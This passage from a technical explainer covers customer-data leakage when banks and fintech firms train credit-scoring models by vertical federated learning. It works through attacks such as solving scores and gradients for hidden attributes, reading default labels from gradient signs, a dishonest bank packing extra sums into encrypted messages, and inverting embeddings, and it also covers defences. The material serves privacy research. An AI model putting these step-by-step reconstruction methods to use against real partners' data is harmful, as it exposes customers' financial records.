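# Customer-data leakage in credit scoring by vertical federated learning between banks and fintech firms

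## How a bank and a fintech lender train one credit model on split customer data

Vertical federated learning lets organisations that hold different attributes of the same people train one machine-learning model together without exchanging the raw records. If the combined data were a table with a row for each customer and a column for each attribute, a vertical cut would leave each organisation with some of the columns for all of the customers. Google proposed federated learning in 2016 for the opposite case, in which millions of phones hold the same columns for different users. Researchers later applied the idea to companies, as Liu, Kang and colleagues recount in *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022).

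Consumer credit is a standard application of vertical federated learning. A bank that wants to predict repayment has loan and transaction records, but only for people who deal with it regularly, while an internet company has behavioural data on many of the same people. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2023) uses this pairing as its main illustration. More attributes usually make a better model, but data-protection law and commercial caution discourage firms from handing their customer tables to each other. Under vertical federated learning, each firm keeps its own table and shares numbers calculated from it, so the customers' privacy depends on how much a recipient can work out from those numbers.

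Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of a bank that decides on credit-card applications. The bank holds each person's age and income, and a fintech firm holds the same person's deposits and frequency of online shopping. The bank also holds the labels, which are the outcomes the model learns to predict, assumed here to be whether past customers defaulted. The party with the labels is the active party, and a party that supplies only attributes is a passive party. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *UIFV*, describe a version in which a third organisation, an assessment agency, uses the customers' labels to coordinate training between the bank and the fintech. In that version, the agency is the active party and the bank is a passive party. Below, the bank holds the labels unless the text names the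 agency.

### Matching the customers

Before training, the firms must find the customers they have in common and put them in the same order, a step called entity alignment. In the simplest method, which Yang, Chai and colleagues describe but reject, both firms run their customer identifiers through the same one-way hash function, a calculation that turns an identifier into a scrambled code and cannot practically be run backwards. One firm sends its codes and the other looks for matches. However, the recipient can hash every possible identifier and compare the results with the codes it received. Phone numbers and national identity numbers are few enough for a computer to try them all.

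The more common method uses a blind signature. The fintech creates an RSA key pair, sends the bank the public key (a modulus N and an exponent e), and keeps the private exponent d. The bank hashes a customer's identifier to a number h, draws a random number r, and sends h·rᵉ, which looks random to the fintech. The fintech raises this to the power d and returns the result, hᵈ·r (all arithmetic is modulo N). It also sends the signatures hᵈ of its own customers. The bank divides out r and checks whether the resulting signature matches any of them. It can no longer test guessed identifiers on its own, because only the fintech can produce a signature.

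Protocols with this purpose are called private set intersection. They hide the customers outside the overlap, but Liu and colleagues point out that they still reveal the common ones. The bank therefore learns which of its customers also have an account with the fintech. If the fintech lends mainly to people whom banks turn down, having an account there could by itself sway a credit officer.

Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017), in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data*, designed a way to hide the overlap too. Each firm turns names, birth dates and similar details into strings of bits and sends them to a coordinator. The coordinator measures how similar the strings are, so that "Klara Jovel" in one file can match "Clara Jovel" in the other. It then sends each firm a new row order and an encrypted list of ones and zeros that marks the matching rows. Neither firm can read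 the list, so neither learns who the common customers are or how many they share, but the coordinator knows both. Hardy and colleagues admit one small leak. The protocol cuts the longer file to the length of the shorter one, so the longer file's owner learns that nobody in the discarded rows is a customer of the other firm. They also warn that badly chosen settings leave the bit strings open to code-breaking.

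### Logistic regression under encryption

Logistic regression, the traditional credit-scoring model, multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. When the data are split, the total is a + b, where a is the bank's weighted sum of age and income and b is the fintech's weighted sum of deposits and purchases. The probability of default is 1/(1 + e^−(a+b)). The label y is +1 for a customer who defaulted and −1 for one who did not.

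Training adjusts the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the error, and that direction is the gradient. To calculate it, each side needs something from the other, and homomorphic encryption lets them exchange it unread. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The Paillier scheme, the common choice here, supports only two operations: adding two encrypted numbers, and multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one. The exact logistic gradient contains an exponential, which these operations cannot produce, so Hardy and colleagues replace the logistic loss with a quadratic approximation, log 2 − ½y(a+b) + ⅛(a+b)². Its gradient needs one number per customer:

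d = ¼a + ¼b − ½y

The gradient for each firm's weights is the average of d times that firm's attributes. For example, if ¼a is 0.10 and ¼b is 0.05, d is −0.35 for a customer who defaulted and 0.65 for one who did not. The bank multiplies d by the customer's income, and the fintech multiplies it by the customer's deposits. The value of d must stay encrypted because anyone who could read it would know from its sign whether the customer had defaulted.

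The messages in each round go in this order:

1. The coordinator, which made the key pair at the outset and gave both firms the public key, sends the current weights to the bank.
2. The bank picks a batch of customers, calculates ¼a − ½y for each, and sends these numbers to the fintech in encrypted form, along with the weights and the list of rows.
3. The fintech adds its own ¼b under encryption, which gives an encrypted d for each customer. It multiplies each d by its own attributes, sums over the batch, and sends the encrypted d's and the encrypted sums to the bank.
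4. The bank does the same multiplication with its own attributes and forwards both sets of encrypted sums to the coordinator.
5. The coordinator decrypts the sums, updates the weights and starts the next round.

The encrypted ones and zeros from the matching step multiply each row's contribution, so a row without a match adds an encrypted zero. Only the coordinator can decrypt, and it receives sums over a batch, never a single customer's d. All three parties see the weights and can derive the gradients from changes in them. Hardy and colleagues do not treat the gradients as private, but they note that if a batch happens to contain only one matched customer, the gradient reveals that customer's label. They propose choosing the batch size to make this unlikely.

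*Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) makes the last steps more secure in its protocol for linear regression. Each firm adds a random number to its encrypted gradient before sending it to the coordinator. The coordinator decrypts the masked gradient and returns it, and the firm subtracts its random number. Each firm ends up with only the weights for its own attributes. *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol without this masking, in which the coordinator decrypts the plain gradients and sends them back to the firms.

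### A split neural network

A neural network can also straddle several organisations. Each party runs a bottom model on its own attributes and obtains an embedding, a list of numbers that stands in for the customer's record. The active party feeds all the embeddings into a top model, which produces the score. With K parties, where party k holds attributes xₖ and a bottom model fₖ with parameters θₖ, the embedding is Hₖ = fₖ(θₖ; xₖ), and Yang, Chen and colleagues write the training objective as:

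minimise E[ L( f_top(H₁, …, H_K), y ) ] over θ₁, …, θ_K and θ_top

Here L is the loss, which measures how far the score is from the label y, and E is the average over the training customers. In the three-party example, the agency holds the labels, the top model and its own bottom model, and the bank and the fintech each hold one bottom model.

In each training round, a passive party sends one message and receives one, and the basic protocol encrypts neither. The fintech runs a batch of customers through its bottom model and sends the embeddings to the agency. The agency finishes computing the scores, compares them with the labels, updates the top model, and sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to each embedding. The fintech combines that gradient with the internal derivatives of its own model to adjust its parameters. This exchange does not give the agency the deposit or purchase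 records, or the fintech the labels. However, both messages are specific to individual customers, because each embedding is a function of one person's attributes and each returned gradient depends on one person's label.

Liu and colleagues rank the possible protections from weakest to strongest. At the weakest level, other parties can see the labels or the models. The basic protocol keeps data and models private but leaves the messages between parties readable. Protocols at the next level encrypt the messages, as the regression design does, but each party can still read the batch gradients of its own model. Stricter protocols hide the whole training process and release only the trained models. The strictest also hide the models and release only the scores, which takes a lot of computation.

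The stricter levels of protection depend on secure multi-party computation, a family of protocols that let several parties compute a result together and see only that result. The most common building block is secret sharing. To share an income of 40, a party picks a random number, gives it to one computer, and gives 40 minus that number to another (in practice, modulo some large number). Neither share alone reveals the income, but the computers can add or multiply shared values and combine their shares at the end to get the answer.

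Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to the output so that no single person's record can change the result by much. In its standard form, a procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs, P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]. With ε = 1, including someone can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. A party can also add noise to its own data before sending anything, which Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025) call local differential privacy in *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning*. Adding noise takes less computing time than encryption, but it reduces accuracy more because encryption leaves the arithmetic almost intact.

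### SecureBoost trees

Many lenders prefer decision trees, which sort customers by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether deposits exceed some threshold. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. *SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) adapts XGBoost, a widely used version of this method, to vertically split data. Its protocol needs no third party because the bank, as the active party, makes the encryption keys itself.

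To choose a question, the algorithm needs two numbers for each customer. For a default model these are g = p − y and h = p(1 − p), where p is the current predicted probability and y is now 1 for default and 0 otherwise. Since g is positive for every customer who repaid and negative for every defaulter, the bank encrypts both numbers before it sends them to the fintech. The fintech sorts customers into bins by deposits, for instance from the lowest tenth to the highest, and adds up the encrypted g's and h's within each bin. It returns only the sums. The bank decrypts them and tries each boundary between bins as a possible threshold. For a threshold that sends some customers left and the rest right, with G and H as the sums of g and h in each group, the gain is

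½ [ G_left²/(H_left + λ) + G_right²/(H_right + λ) − G_all²/(H_all + λ) ] − γ

where λ and γ are constants that discourage overcomplicated trees. If the best split lies in the fintech's data, the bank sends the fintech the position of the winning attribute and bin. The fintech looks up the real threshold, stores it in a private table under a record number, and returns that number with a list of the customers who go left. The bank never learns that the question was "deposits above 5,000?", though it does learn how the answer divides the customers. Because the sums equal those that pooled data would produce, Cheng and colleagues prove that the finished model is identical to an ordinary XGBoost model trained on one combined table.

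Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol leaks information to both sides. The bank sees which customers fall on each side of every split and the sums for every bin. The fintech can see which customers end up in the same leaf, the final group at the bottom of a tree, and customers in the same leaf usually share an outcome. As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues propose that the bank build the first tree, which reveals the most, from its own attributes alone, and that all the leaves stay on the bank's side.

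Designers can choose which way information flows between the parties. Qian and colleagues call SecureBoost's approach "label-scattering" because it sends information about the labels to the other parties. In the alternative, "feature-gathering", the fintech sends information about its attributes, such as how customers rank by deposits, to the party with the labels.

### Scoring an applicant

After training, no single party has the whole model, so scoring also takes cooperation. In Luo and colleagues' example, the bank starts by sending the fintech a request with the applicant's identifier, so even before any calculation, the fintech learns that this person has applied for a card.

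How the firms score an applicant depends on the design. In the regression protocol of *Federated Machine Learning*, each firm sends its weighted sum for that applicant to the coordinator, which adds them up. Unlike in training, the coordinator sees a figure from each firm for one identifiable person. In a split network, the fintech sends a new embedding. In SecureBoost, the bank follows each tree down and, at any node that belongs to the fintech, sends the fintech the record number and gets back "left" or "right". Cheng and colleagues give the example of a customer whose bill payment of 4,367 is below a threshold of 5,000. The customer moves to the left branch, where another party holds the next split.

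The active party, here the bank, receives the confidence score, which in this case is a probability of default. Luo and colleagues point out that even a perfectly secure protocol, which discloses nothing during the computation, must reveal this score, and the score is computed partly from the fintech's data. In their setting the active party also knows the trained model, because a bank wants to check and explain its decisions. The fintech may earn a fee per query, so the bank can keep accumulating scores for as long as the contract runs.

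### Who the coordinator is

The word "coordinator" can refer to at least three jobs, and if a project document doesn't specify which one, the main privacy question remains open.

In encrypted regression, the coordinator holds the decryption key. Qian and colleagues note that such coordinators mostly distribute keys and hardly take part in training. The coordinator needs no customer data of its own, but it could read every encrypted message that reached it, so the designs are safe only if it does not conspire with either firm. *Federated Machine Learning* suggests that a government authority or a secure area inside a computer chip could serve as coordinator. Weng and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Chinese fintech company Ant Group, are sceptical. They report that in practice one of the participants usually runs the coordinator for convenience, and expect that in a partnership with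 an e-commerce company it would be the financial institution. They add that researchers have already used side channels to break into such chips. A project can also do without a third-party key holder, as SecureBoost does and as *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (2019) proposes for regression.

In a split network, the coordinator holds the labels and the top model. It receives the embeddings and sees the scores, so it receives customer information by design. In *UIFV*, the assessment agency is the coordinator. Default records arise at lenders, so the agency can hold them only if a lender has passed them on or the agency collects them in some other capacity.

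A licensed credit bureau has legal permission to collect information about borrowers and pass it to lenders, and the data of a joint project may have to go through it. The licence does not determine the bureau's role in the cryptographic protocol. The bureau might hold the key, or the labels and the top model, or all of these, or it might only relay messages that it cannot read. The agency in *UIFV* is a party with labels, and the paper does not discuss its legal standing.

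### Attackers and what they want

Most security claims in this field concern an honest-but-curious party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. An example is a bank's data-science team that keeps the embeddings from a training run and experiments on them. A malicious party breaks the protocol. *Federated Machine Learning* gives the example of a firm that enters zeros for everything except one attribute of one customer to isolate the other side's weighted sum for that customer, and argues that the distorted results would alert the partner. The distinction between the two types is not always clear. Weng and colleagues call their SecureBoost attacker semi-honest, a synonym for honest-but-curious, even though it hides identifying codes in the unused digits of the numbers it encrypts.

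Collusion is the third possibility. If the key holder shares its key with the bank, the bank can decrypt the fintech's figures for each customer. If the bank runs the key server itself, it can do this without colluding. With several passive parties, the active party may also collude with some of them against the rest. In the extreme case, all parties but one collude against the remaining one, and Luo and colleagues observe that this is automatically the situation when there are only two parties.

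Attackers also differ in what they know. Luo and colleagues assume that the active party has the full trained model and knows the names, types and ranges of the fintech's attributes. Yang, Chen and colleagues assume that the active party cannot see the fintech's bottom model but receives the embeddings it produces. Some attackers also have auxiliary data, meaning records similar to those of the target's customers.

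| What can leak | Usual owner | Where it is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute values, such as deposits | Fintech | Embeddings; SecureBoost's lists of who goes left; the final scores; regression messages, to anyone who has the key |
| Default labels | Bank or agency | Gradients returned in a split network; the grouping of customers in tree leaves; small regression batches |
| The customer list | Both firms | The result of the matching step; requests to score an applicant |
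| The model | Each party, for its own part | Weights that the protocol shares with everyone, as in Hardy and colleagues; copies released so that the bank can explain decisions |

### The Taiwan credit data

Banks do not publish customer files, so most experiments on these risks use one public dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. It records 23 attributes for each customer, including credit limit, sex, education, marital status, age, and monthly bills and payments, and a label for default. Researchers simulate a partnership by dividing the columns between imaginary firms. Weng and colleagues gave 13 attributes and the labels to one firm and 10 attributes to the other, while Cheng and colleagues split the table in half.

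The records date from 2005 and describe a single issuer's existing cardholders, whereas a lender in the running example scores applicants. All 30,000 customers appear on both sides of the split, so the data cannot be used to test how well matching works or what it reveals. The most serious limit is that the columns assigned to the fintech also come from the bank's file, and one month's bill is a good predictor of the next. Luo and colleagues found that an attacker infers hidden attributes more easily when they correlate strongly with the attributes it already holds. An experiment that puts some of the monthly bills on each side may therefore make reconstruction look easier than it would be between a bank's income records and a shopping platform's purchase counts.

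## What can be proved about leakage from scores and gradients

Some leaks in vertical federated learning can be proved with algebra alone. A bank that holds the right numbers can calculate a customer's hidden attribute exactly. Luo and colleagues showed this for the scores that the bank receives once the model is in use. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, did the same for the gradients that each firm receives during training. All of these proofs assume conditions that a real project may not meet.

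### What the bank can work out from one score

In logistic regression, anyone who has the probability v can compute the weighted total, which equals ln(v/(1 − v)). The bank can then subtract its own part of the total, which it knows, to get the fintech's part. If the fintech supplies a single attribute and the bank knows its weight, dividing the fintech's part by that weight gives the attribute's value. Luo and colleagues call this the equality solving attack.

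Suppose the trained model is

total = 1.5 − 0.02 × age − 0.3 × income − 0.25 × deposits

with income and deposits in thousands. An applicant aged 25, with an income of 2,000 and deposits of 8,000, has a total of −1.6 and a default probability of 0.168. The bank receives 0.168 and calculates:

1. The total is ln(0.168/0.832) = −1.600.
2. The bank's own part, including the constant, is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4.
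3. The fintech's part is −1.600 − 0.4 = −2.000. Dividing by −0.25 gives deposits of 8.0 thousand.

With more digits in the arithmetic, the answer is 7,999.5. The remaining error of 0.5 comes from cutting the score to three decimals. A default model also gives the probability of repayment, but this equals 1 − v, so it does not give the bank a second equation.

A model with more than two classes gives the bank more to work with. Suppose it sorts applicants into c risk grades. Each grade k has its own weighted total zₖ, and the probability of the grade is vₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_c)). Taking logarithms gives ln vₖ = zₖ minus a term that is the same for every grade. The bank doesn't know that term, but it drops out when the bank subtracts one grade's equation from the next:

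ln vₖ − ln vₖ₊₁ = zₖ − zₖ₊₁

This gives c − 1 linear equations in the fintech's attributes. If the equations are independent, the bank can solve exactly for up to c − 1 unknown attributes.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with three classes and the following weights.

| Class | Age | Income | Deposits | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
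| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

The customer is 25, earns 2,000, has deposits of 8,000 and shops online 3 times. The bank knows the age and the income, and it receives the scores 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. The logarithms of neighbouring scores differ by 2.334 and 0.539. In those differences the customer's age and income account for −0.1 and 2.05, which the bank subtracts. It is left with

0.0003 × deposits + 0.01 × purchases = 2.434

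−0.0002 × deposits + 0.03 × purchases = −1.511

Solving gives deposits of 8,011.8 and 3.046 purchases. The small errors again arise because the scores have only three decimals. A plain default model therefore exposes one attribute in this way, while a model that returns a probability for each of five risk grades would expose four.

### More unknowns than equations

If the fintech supplies two attributes to a default model, the bank has one equation and two unknowns, and no algebra will give it both values. It can still narrow them down. Add monthly purchases to the first example, with a weight of −0.1, and raise the constant to 1.8. A customer with deposits of 8,000 and 3 purchases again scores 0.168, and the bank can conclude that

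0.25 × deposits + 0.1 × purchases = 2.3

If the bank knows that nobody makes more than 10 purchases, the deposits must lie between 5,200 and 9,200. Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, base their attacks on this bounded set of possible answers. Their best guess is roughly the set's centre, which minimises the worst possible error. Here the centre is 7,200, which can be wrong by at most 2,000.

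Luo and colleagues instead guess the solution with the smallest values overall, and prove that its squared error per attribute is at most the average of 2x², where x is the true value on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Taiwan credit data, this bound is 0.14. Guessing zero for every attribute, without using any scores, would give an average squared error of 0.07, exactly half the bound. Most of the scaled values in that dataset are close to zero, so a small error on it is weak evidence that the attacker learned much from the scores.

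Collecting more scores doesn't help this kind of attack because, as Rassouli and colleagues point out, each new applicant adds one equation but also a new set of unknowns. To benefit from more scores, an attacker has to exploit patterns across customers, as Luo and colleagues do with a neural network that learns to generate plausible values.

Many scores do help a bank that doesn't know the fintech's weight. Rassouli and colleagues prove that if the fintech has one attribute and the bank knows only the signs of the weight and the constant, the bank's error in estimating the attribute shrinks towards zero as scores accumulate. Suppose that, after the bank removes its own part, the remainders run from −0.2 to −2.7 across thousands of applicants, and that deposits range from 0 to 10,000. With so many applicants, some probably have deposits near each end of the range. The bank matches −0.2 to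 zero deposits and −2.7 to 10,000, and so estimates deposits of 8,000 for an applicant at −2.2. The result depends on the bank knowing the true range. If the fintech had described the attribute as running from 0 to a million, the same matching would give values a hundred times too high.

### Decision trees

A single decision tree returns a class without a probability, so the bank has no equation to solve. Luo and colleagues show that it can instead eliminate paths through the tree. Their example is a small tree with five paths. The bank knows that the applicant is 25 and earns 2,000, which rules out all but two paths, and these split at a question about deposits. Only one of them ends in class 1, the predicted class, so the bank learns that the deposits exceed 5,000. If several of the remaining paths had ended in class 1, the bank would have had to pick one at random.

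The attack gives the bank a range rather than an exact value, and it works only if the bank can read the fintech's thresholds. In SecureBoost the bank cannot read them, so the attack would reveal no more than the left-or-right answers the bank already receives during scoring. Elimination also becomes impractical with many trees, because if 40 of 100 trees vote for one class, there are about 10²⁸ possible sets of 40.

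### What each firm can work out from its gradients

Encrypted logistic regression hides each customer's d = ¼a + ¼b − ½y, but each firm needs its own gradient in readable form to update its weights. That gradient is the batch average of d times the firm's own attributes, and Hu and colleagues observe that the firm knows everything in it except the d's.

Take a batch of two customers and a bank with two attributes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first customer has an age of 0.5 and an income of 0.2, and the second has 0.8 and 0.6. The bank's decrypted gradient, multiplied by the batch size, is 0.345 for age and 0.32 for income. So

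0.5 × d₁ + 0.8 × d₂ = 0.345

0.2 × d₁ + 0.6 × d₂ = 0.32

and the bank finds that d₁ = −0.35 and d₂ = 0.65. It knows its own a and y for each customer, so it can subtract them and obtain b, the fintech's weighted sum. In general the bank has one equation for each of its attributes and one unknown for each customer in the batch. Hu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, with probability one, whenever the batch contains no more customers than the bank has attributes.

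For a bank with 13 attributes, the limit is therefore a batch of 13 customers. At that size, each pass through 27,000 customers would take about 2,077 encrypted rounds. With the batch size of 256 in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the bank would have 13 equations for 256 unknowns. An honest bank could still fall within the limit by accident. If 29,960 customers are split into batches of 256, the last batch holds only 8 people, and a program that processes that batch unchanged exposes all eight.

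The proof also assumes that the attributes vary continuously. But credit files contain many categories, such as sex and marital status, and two customers in a batch may share the same values. A bank that turns a category into several yes-or-no columns adds more columns than independent equations, so 13 columns may give fewer than 13 independent equations.

If the fintech has only one attribute, such as deposits, b is that attribute times a weight the bank cannot see. Dividing one customer's b by another's in the same batch cancels the weight and gives the ratio of their deposits. Because batches change with every pass, the bank can chain these ratios across customers who started in different batches. Hu and colleagues prove that with m batches per pass, at most ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 passes are enough for this with high probability, which is 12 passes for 2,077 batches. The bank then compares a customer's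 b at two moments in training. Between them, the weight changes by an amount proportional to the deposits, so b changes by the deposits squared times a number the bank can calculate. Dividing by that number and taking the square root gives the deposits, except for their sign.

Hu and colleagues prove that this method cannot determine the fintech's attributes if there are two or more. A customer's two attributes can be drawn as one arrow and the two weights as another. Turning both arrows through the same angle leaves b unchanged at every step of training. For example, attributes (0.3, 0.4) with weights (1, 0) give 0.3, and so do attributes (−0.4, 0.3) with weights (0, 1). Infinitely many customer files would therefore have produced the numbers the bank saw.

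This protection is limited. A bank that knows deposits cannot be negative can reject the second file in the example, and Luo and colleagues assume that banks know such ranges. Hu and colleagues also require that the bank not know the fintech's starting weights, but in the protocol by Hardy and colleagues, all parties see all the weights in every round. Each b the bank recovers under that protocol gives a linear equation with known coefficients in that customer's attributes, and the bank gets another equation each time the customer appears in a new batch. If the fintech held ten attributes per customer, the bank could work them out after about ten passes through the data, provided the batches were small enough and the weights changed enough between passes.

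### How the fintech recovers the labels

The fintech can do the same calculation with its own gradient if the batch has no more customers than the fintech has attributes. This gives it d for each customer, though it knows neither a nor y. Since ½y is either +½ or −½, the sign of d reveals the label as long as a + b stays between −2 and 2. At the start of training the weights are small, so a + b is small too.

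Hu and colleagues prove that, if all weights start at zero and the attributes are suitably scaled, the rule works for the first log 2 / log(1 + η/4) steps, rounded up, where η is the learning rate. At their rate of 0.01, that is 278 steps. A fintech with 10 attributes can read batches of at most 10 customers, so the guarantee covers 2,780 of 27,000 customers. After that, the rule can fail, but only when the total passes 2 in the direction of the true outcome, meaning that the model is already confident and right about a customer. Large random starting weights would defeat the rule from the beginning but make training less efficient.

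Hu and colleagues checked the rule on the Taiwan credit data with batches of 256 and about half of the attributes on each side. Neither firm had enough attributes to solve for 256 unknowns, so the experiment measures how often the sign is right for someone who already has the d's, and it gives little evidence about how a fintech would get them.

If the bank contributes only the labels and the fintech has all the attributes, only one combination of defaults and repayments fits the fintech's gradient, whatever the batch size. The proof of this doesn't provide a fast way to find that combination, and a batch of 256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations.

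### Breaking the rules to get more equations

Since the attack depends on the number of equations, a dishonest party can try to manufacture some. Hu and colleagues describe how, for a protocol in which the fintech holds the key. The fintech sends the bank an encrypted b for every customer in the batch. The bank is supposed to multiply these by its own attributes, add them up, hide each sum behind a random number and return the sums for decryption. Instead it does the following:

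1. It invents extra columns of random numbers for the customers.
2. It multiplies the encrypted b's by the invented columns as well, which gives it more encrypted sums.
3. It packs several sums into one encrypted number by shifting each into a different range of digits.
4. It adds the usual random mask and asks the fintech to decrypt.
5. It removes the mask and splits the digits apart again.

The fintech sees the expected quantity of random-looking numbers and has no reason to object. A 2,048-bit Paillier key has room for 31 sums of 64 bits each, so the limit rises to 31 times the number of attributes. For the bank with 13 attributes, it goes from 13 customers to 403, so a batch of 256 is no longer safe. For a fintech with 10 attributes, the limit would be 310. A longer key is normally the more cautious choice, but here it makes the problem worse, because 3,072 bits hold 47 sums, which raises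 the bank's limit to 611. If neither firm knows how many attributes the other has, a dishonest firm can also claim to have more than it does.

### Why encryption does not protect the score

Cryptography can prevent leakage through gradients. Hu and colleagues mention, as an alternative, keeping the gradient secret-shared throughout training, which would leave neither firm with equations to solve.

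Scores are different because even a perfectly secure computation gives the bank the score. Equality solving calculates the deposits of 8,000 from only that score, the model's weights and the bank's own attributes, all of which the bank is meant to have. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) also distinguishes attacks that encryption stops, because they need readable intermediate results, from attacks that need only the readable final prediction.

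The parties could give the bank only a decision, with approval for default probabilities under 0.20. The bank would then have an inequality instead of an equation. In the one-attribute example, it could infer from an approval that the deposits exceed about 7,145, but not their exact value. Varasteh (2023), in *Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, explains that banks resist this change because they use exact probabilities to rank applicants, set cut-offs and ration a lending budget.

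Varasteh also shows that the bank can attack a customer whose score is withheld. It can train its own model on its attributes and labels, use it to estimate the missing score, and solve the equations with the estimate. This extends the attack to customers in the training data and to people the bank never asked about. A few real scores for other customers improve the estimates. Unlike the real score used in the original attack, the estimated score depends only on what the bank already holds, so it does not reflect this person's actual deposits. The bank can therefore only make an informed guess, whose accuracy is limited by how closely deposits are related to the bank's own data.

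### Can differential privacy protect the applicant?

Luo and colleagues considered differential privacy as a defence and rejected it. Its requirement is reasonable during training, since one person among 30,000 should hardly affect the model. But when the bank scores an applicant, the sensitive data is that one applicant's record. A model that met this requirement would have to give nearly the same answer for everyone, so it would be useless for deciding who gets a card.

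Strict differential privacy limits how accurate credit decisions can be. If the only output is approve or decline, and the guarantee has to cover any two applicants, the best possible procedure gives the right answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 that is 73 per cent, so more than a quarter of decisions would be wrong. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) argues more generally that differential privacy is too strict when the output is an encoding of a single record, because it has to make any two inputs hard to tell apart.

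But Luo and colleagues require a stronger guarantee than this setting needs. The bank already knows the applicant's age and income, so the guarantee only has to cover pairs of applicants who differ in the fintech's attributes, and the score can still depend freely on the bank's. In the running example, deposits between 0 and 10,000 move the total by at most 2.5. Standard (Laplace) noise for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 3.5, more than the entire effect of deposits, so the bank would do better to use its own model alone. With ε = 10 the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and the score is useful again, but the guarantee is then only that changing the fintech's attributes makes no outcome more than about 22,000 times as likely. The argument therefore holds in the weaker form that a strict guarantee destroys the part of the score that the bank is paying for.

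Even the loose setting gives some protection, because noise of 0.35 in the total means an uncertainty of about 1,400 in the deposits. Fisher information, proposed in *Bounding the Invertibility*, describes this kind of protection better. It measures how strongly a noisy output shifts when the input changes, and a low value means that even a very good estimate must have a large error. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026), which counts vertical federated learning among its applications, tightens the bound for encodings that contain little noise and are hard to reverse mainly because of their geometry. *Inference Privacy* (2024) more directly defines a separate guarantee for the record that someone submits for prediction. A system can meet this guarantee by adding noise to the input or the output.

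The simplest defense is to add noise to the score itself, but this can greatly reduce accuracy. In *PRIVEE*, Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025) applied differential privacy to the scores of a model that predicts income from census data, and accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points at ε = 0.5. Their alternative multiplies each class's score by a random factor, chosen so that the most likely class always keeps the highest score. They prove that any noisy score could have come from infinitely many true scores, but state that this is not differential privacy.

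The proof by Madabushi and colleagues covers only the ranking of classes for one applicant, but the important ranking for a lender is between applicants. With the settings they use in several tests, an applicant whose true default probability is 0.10 could appear with anything from 0.10 to 0.34, and one at 0.20 with anything from 0.20 to 0.68, so the bank could easily put them in the wrong order. They also prove that the protection wears off if the bank asks about the same person repeatedly. Ordinary noise has the same weakness, since averaging 100 fresh answers would cut the uncertainty of 1,400 to 140.

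Other guarantees apply to training. *Flexible Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning with Adaptive Feature Embeddings* (2023) has the fintech add noise to its embeddings before sending them. *PBM-VFL* (2025) reveals only a noisy sum of all the parties' embeddings. Its privacy loss falls in proportion to the number of parties, so a project with one bank and one fintech benefits least. The loss also grows each time a customer reappears in a batch.

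Hu and colleagues add noise to the numbers that firms encrypt in logistic regression, which makes the exact solutions inaccurate and shortens the period in which the sign rule is certain to work. They derive the formula for a differential privacy guarantee but decline to claim that the noise provides one. In their view, such a guarantee hides whether a person is in the data, which both firms already know from matching their customer lists.

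### How likely a lender is to meet the conditions

None of these papers reports how many joint credit models meet the conditions of the proofs, and some of the conditions look unusual. A bank seldom needs a partner that supplies only one attribute, for example, but a fintech may prefer to condense its data into a single risk score and feed only that into the joint model. The bank can then recover that score for every applicant, though not the deposits and purchases behind it.

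The bank must usually also know the weights, as it does in Luo and colleagues' setting. Varasteh proposes that the fintech release deliberately distorted weights while the model still produces exact scores. The bank's equations then give wrong answers, but any explanation the bank bases on those weights is also wrong.

A fintech with several attributes can estimate part of its leakage risk before training starts. Rassouli and colleagues derive upper and lower limits on the error of two simple reconstruction methods, and the fintech can calculate these limits from its own records and the number of classes. The limits depend on how much of the variation in its attributes runs in a single direction. If deposits, savings and card spending rise and fall together, the single equation behind a default score can be enough to determine most of the variation in all three.

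## Experiments in which the bank or agency reconstructs the fintech's customer data

The calculations above recover exact values only if the fintech contributes very few attributes or the firms train in very small batches. A real partnership may meet neither condition, so researchers have tried attacks in which the attacker trains a second model to estimate the hidden attributes with some error.

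### Reversing an embedding

In a split network, the party with the labels receives an embedding for every customer. *UIFV* (Yang et al.) shows how an assessment agency with the labels could reconstruct the fintech's records from these embeddings. The agency trains an inverse network, a small neural network g that takes an embedding H and estimates the record x behind it. Training minimises the squared distance ‖g(H) − x‖² between the estimate and the true record. The agency can then run any customer's embedding through g. The fintech has no way to notice, because the agency only analyses messages that the protocol already sends it.

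To train the inverse network, the agency needs examples of records paired with their embeddings, but the fintech keeps its records and its bottom model to itself. Yang and colleagues consider four kinds of attacker, who get around this in different ways:

- An agency with similar records and queries has data on other people from the same population, with the same attributes that the fintech holds. It can pass these records through the fintech's bottom model, so it gets genuine embeddings for records it knows.
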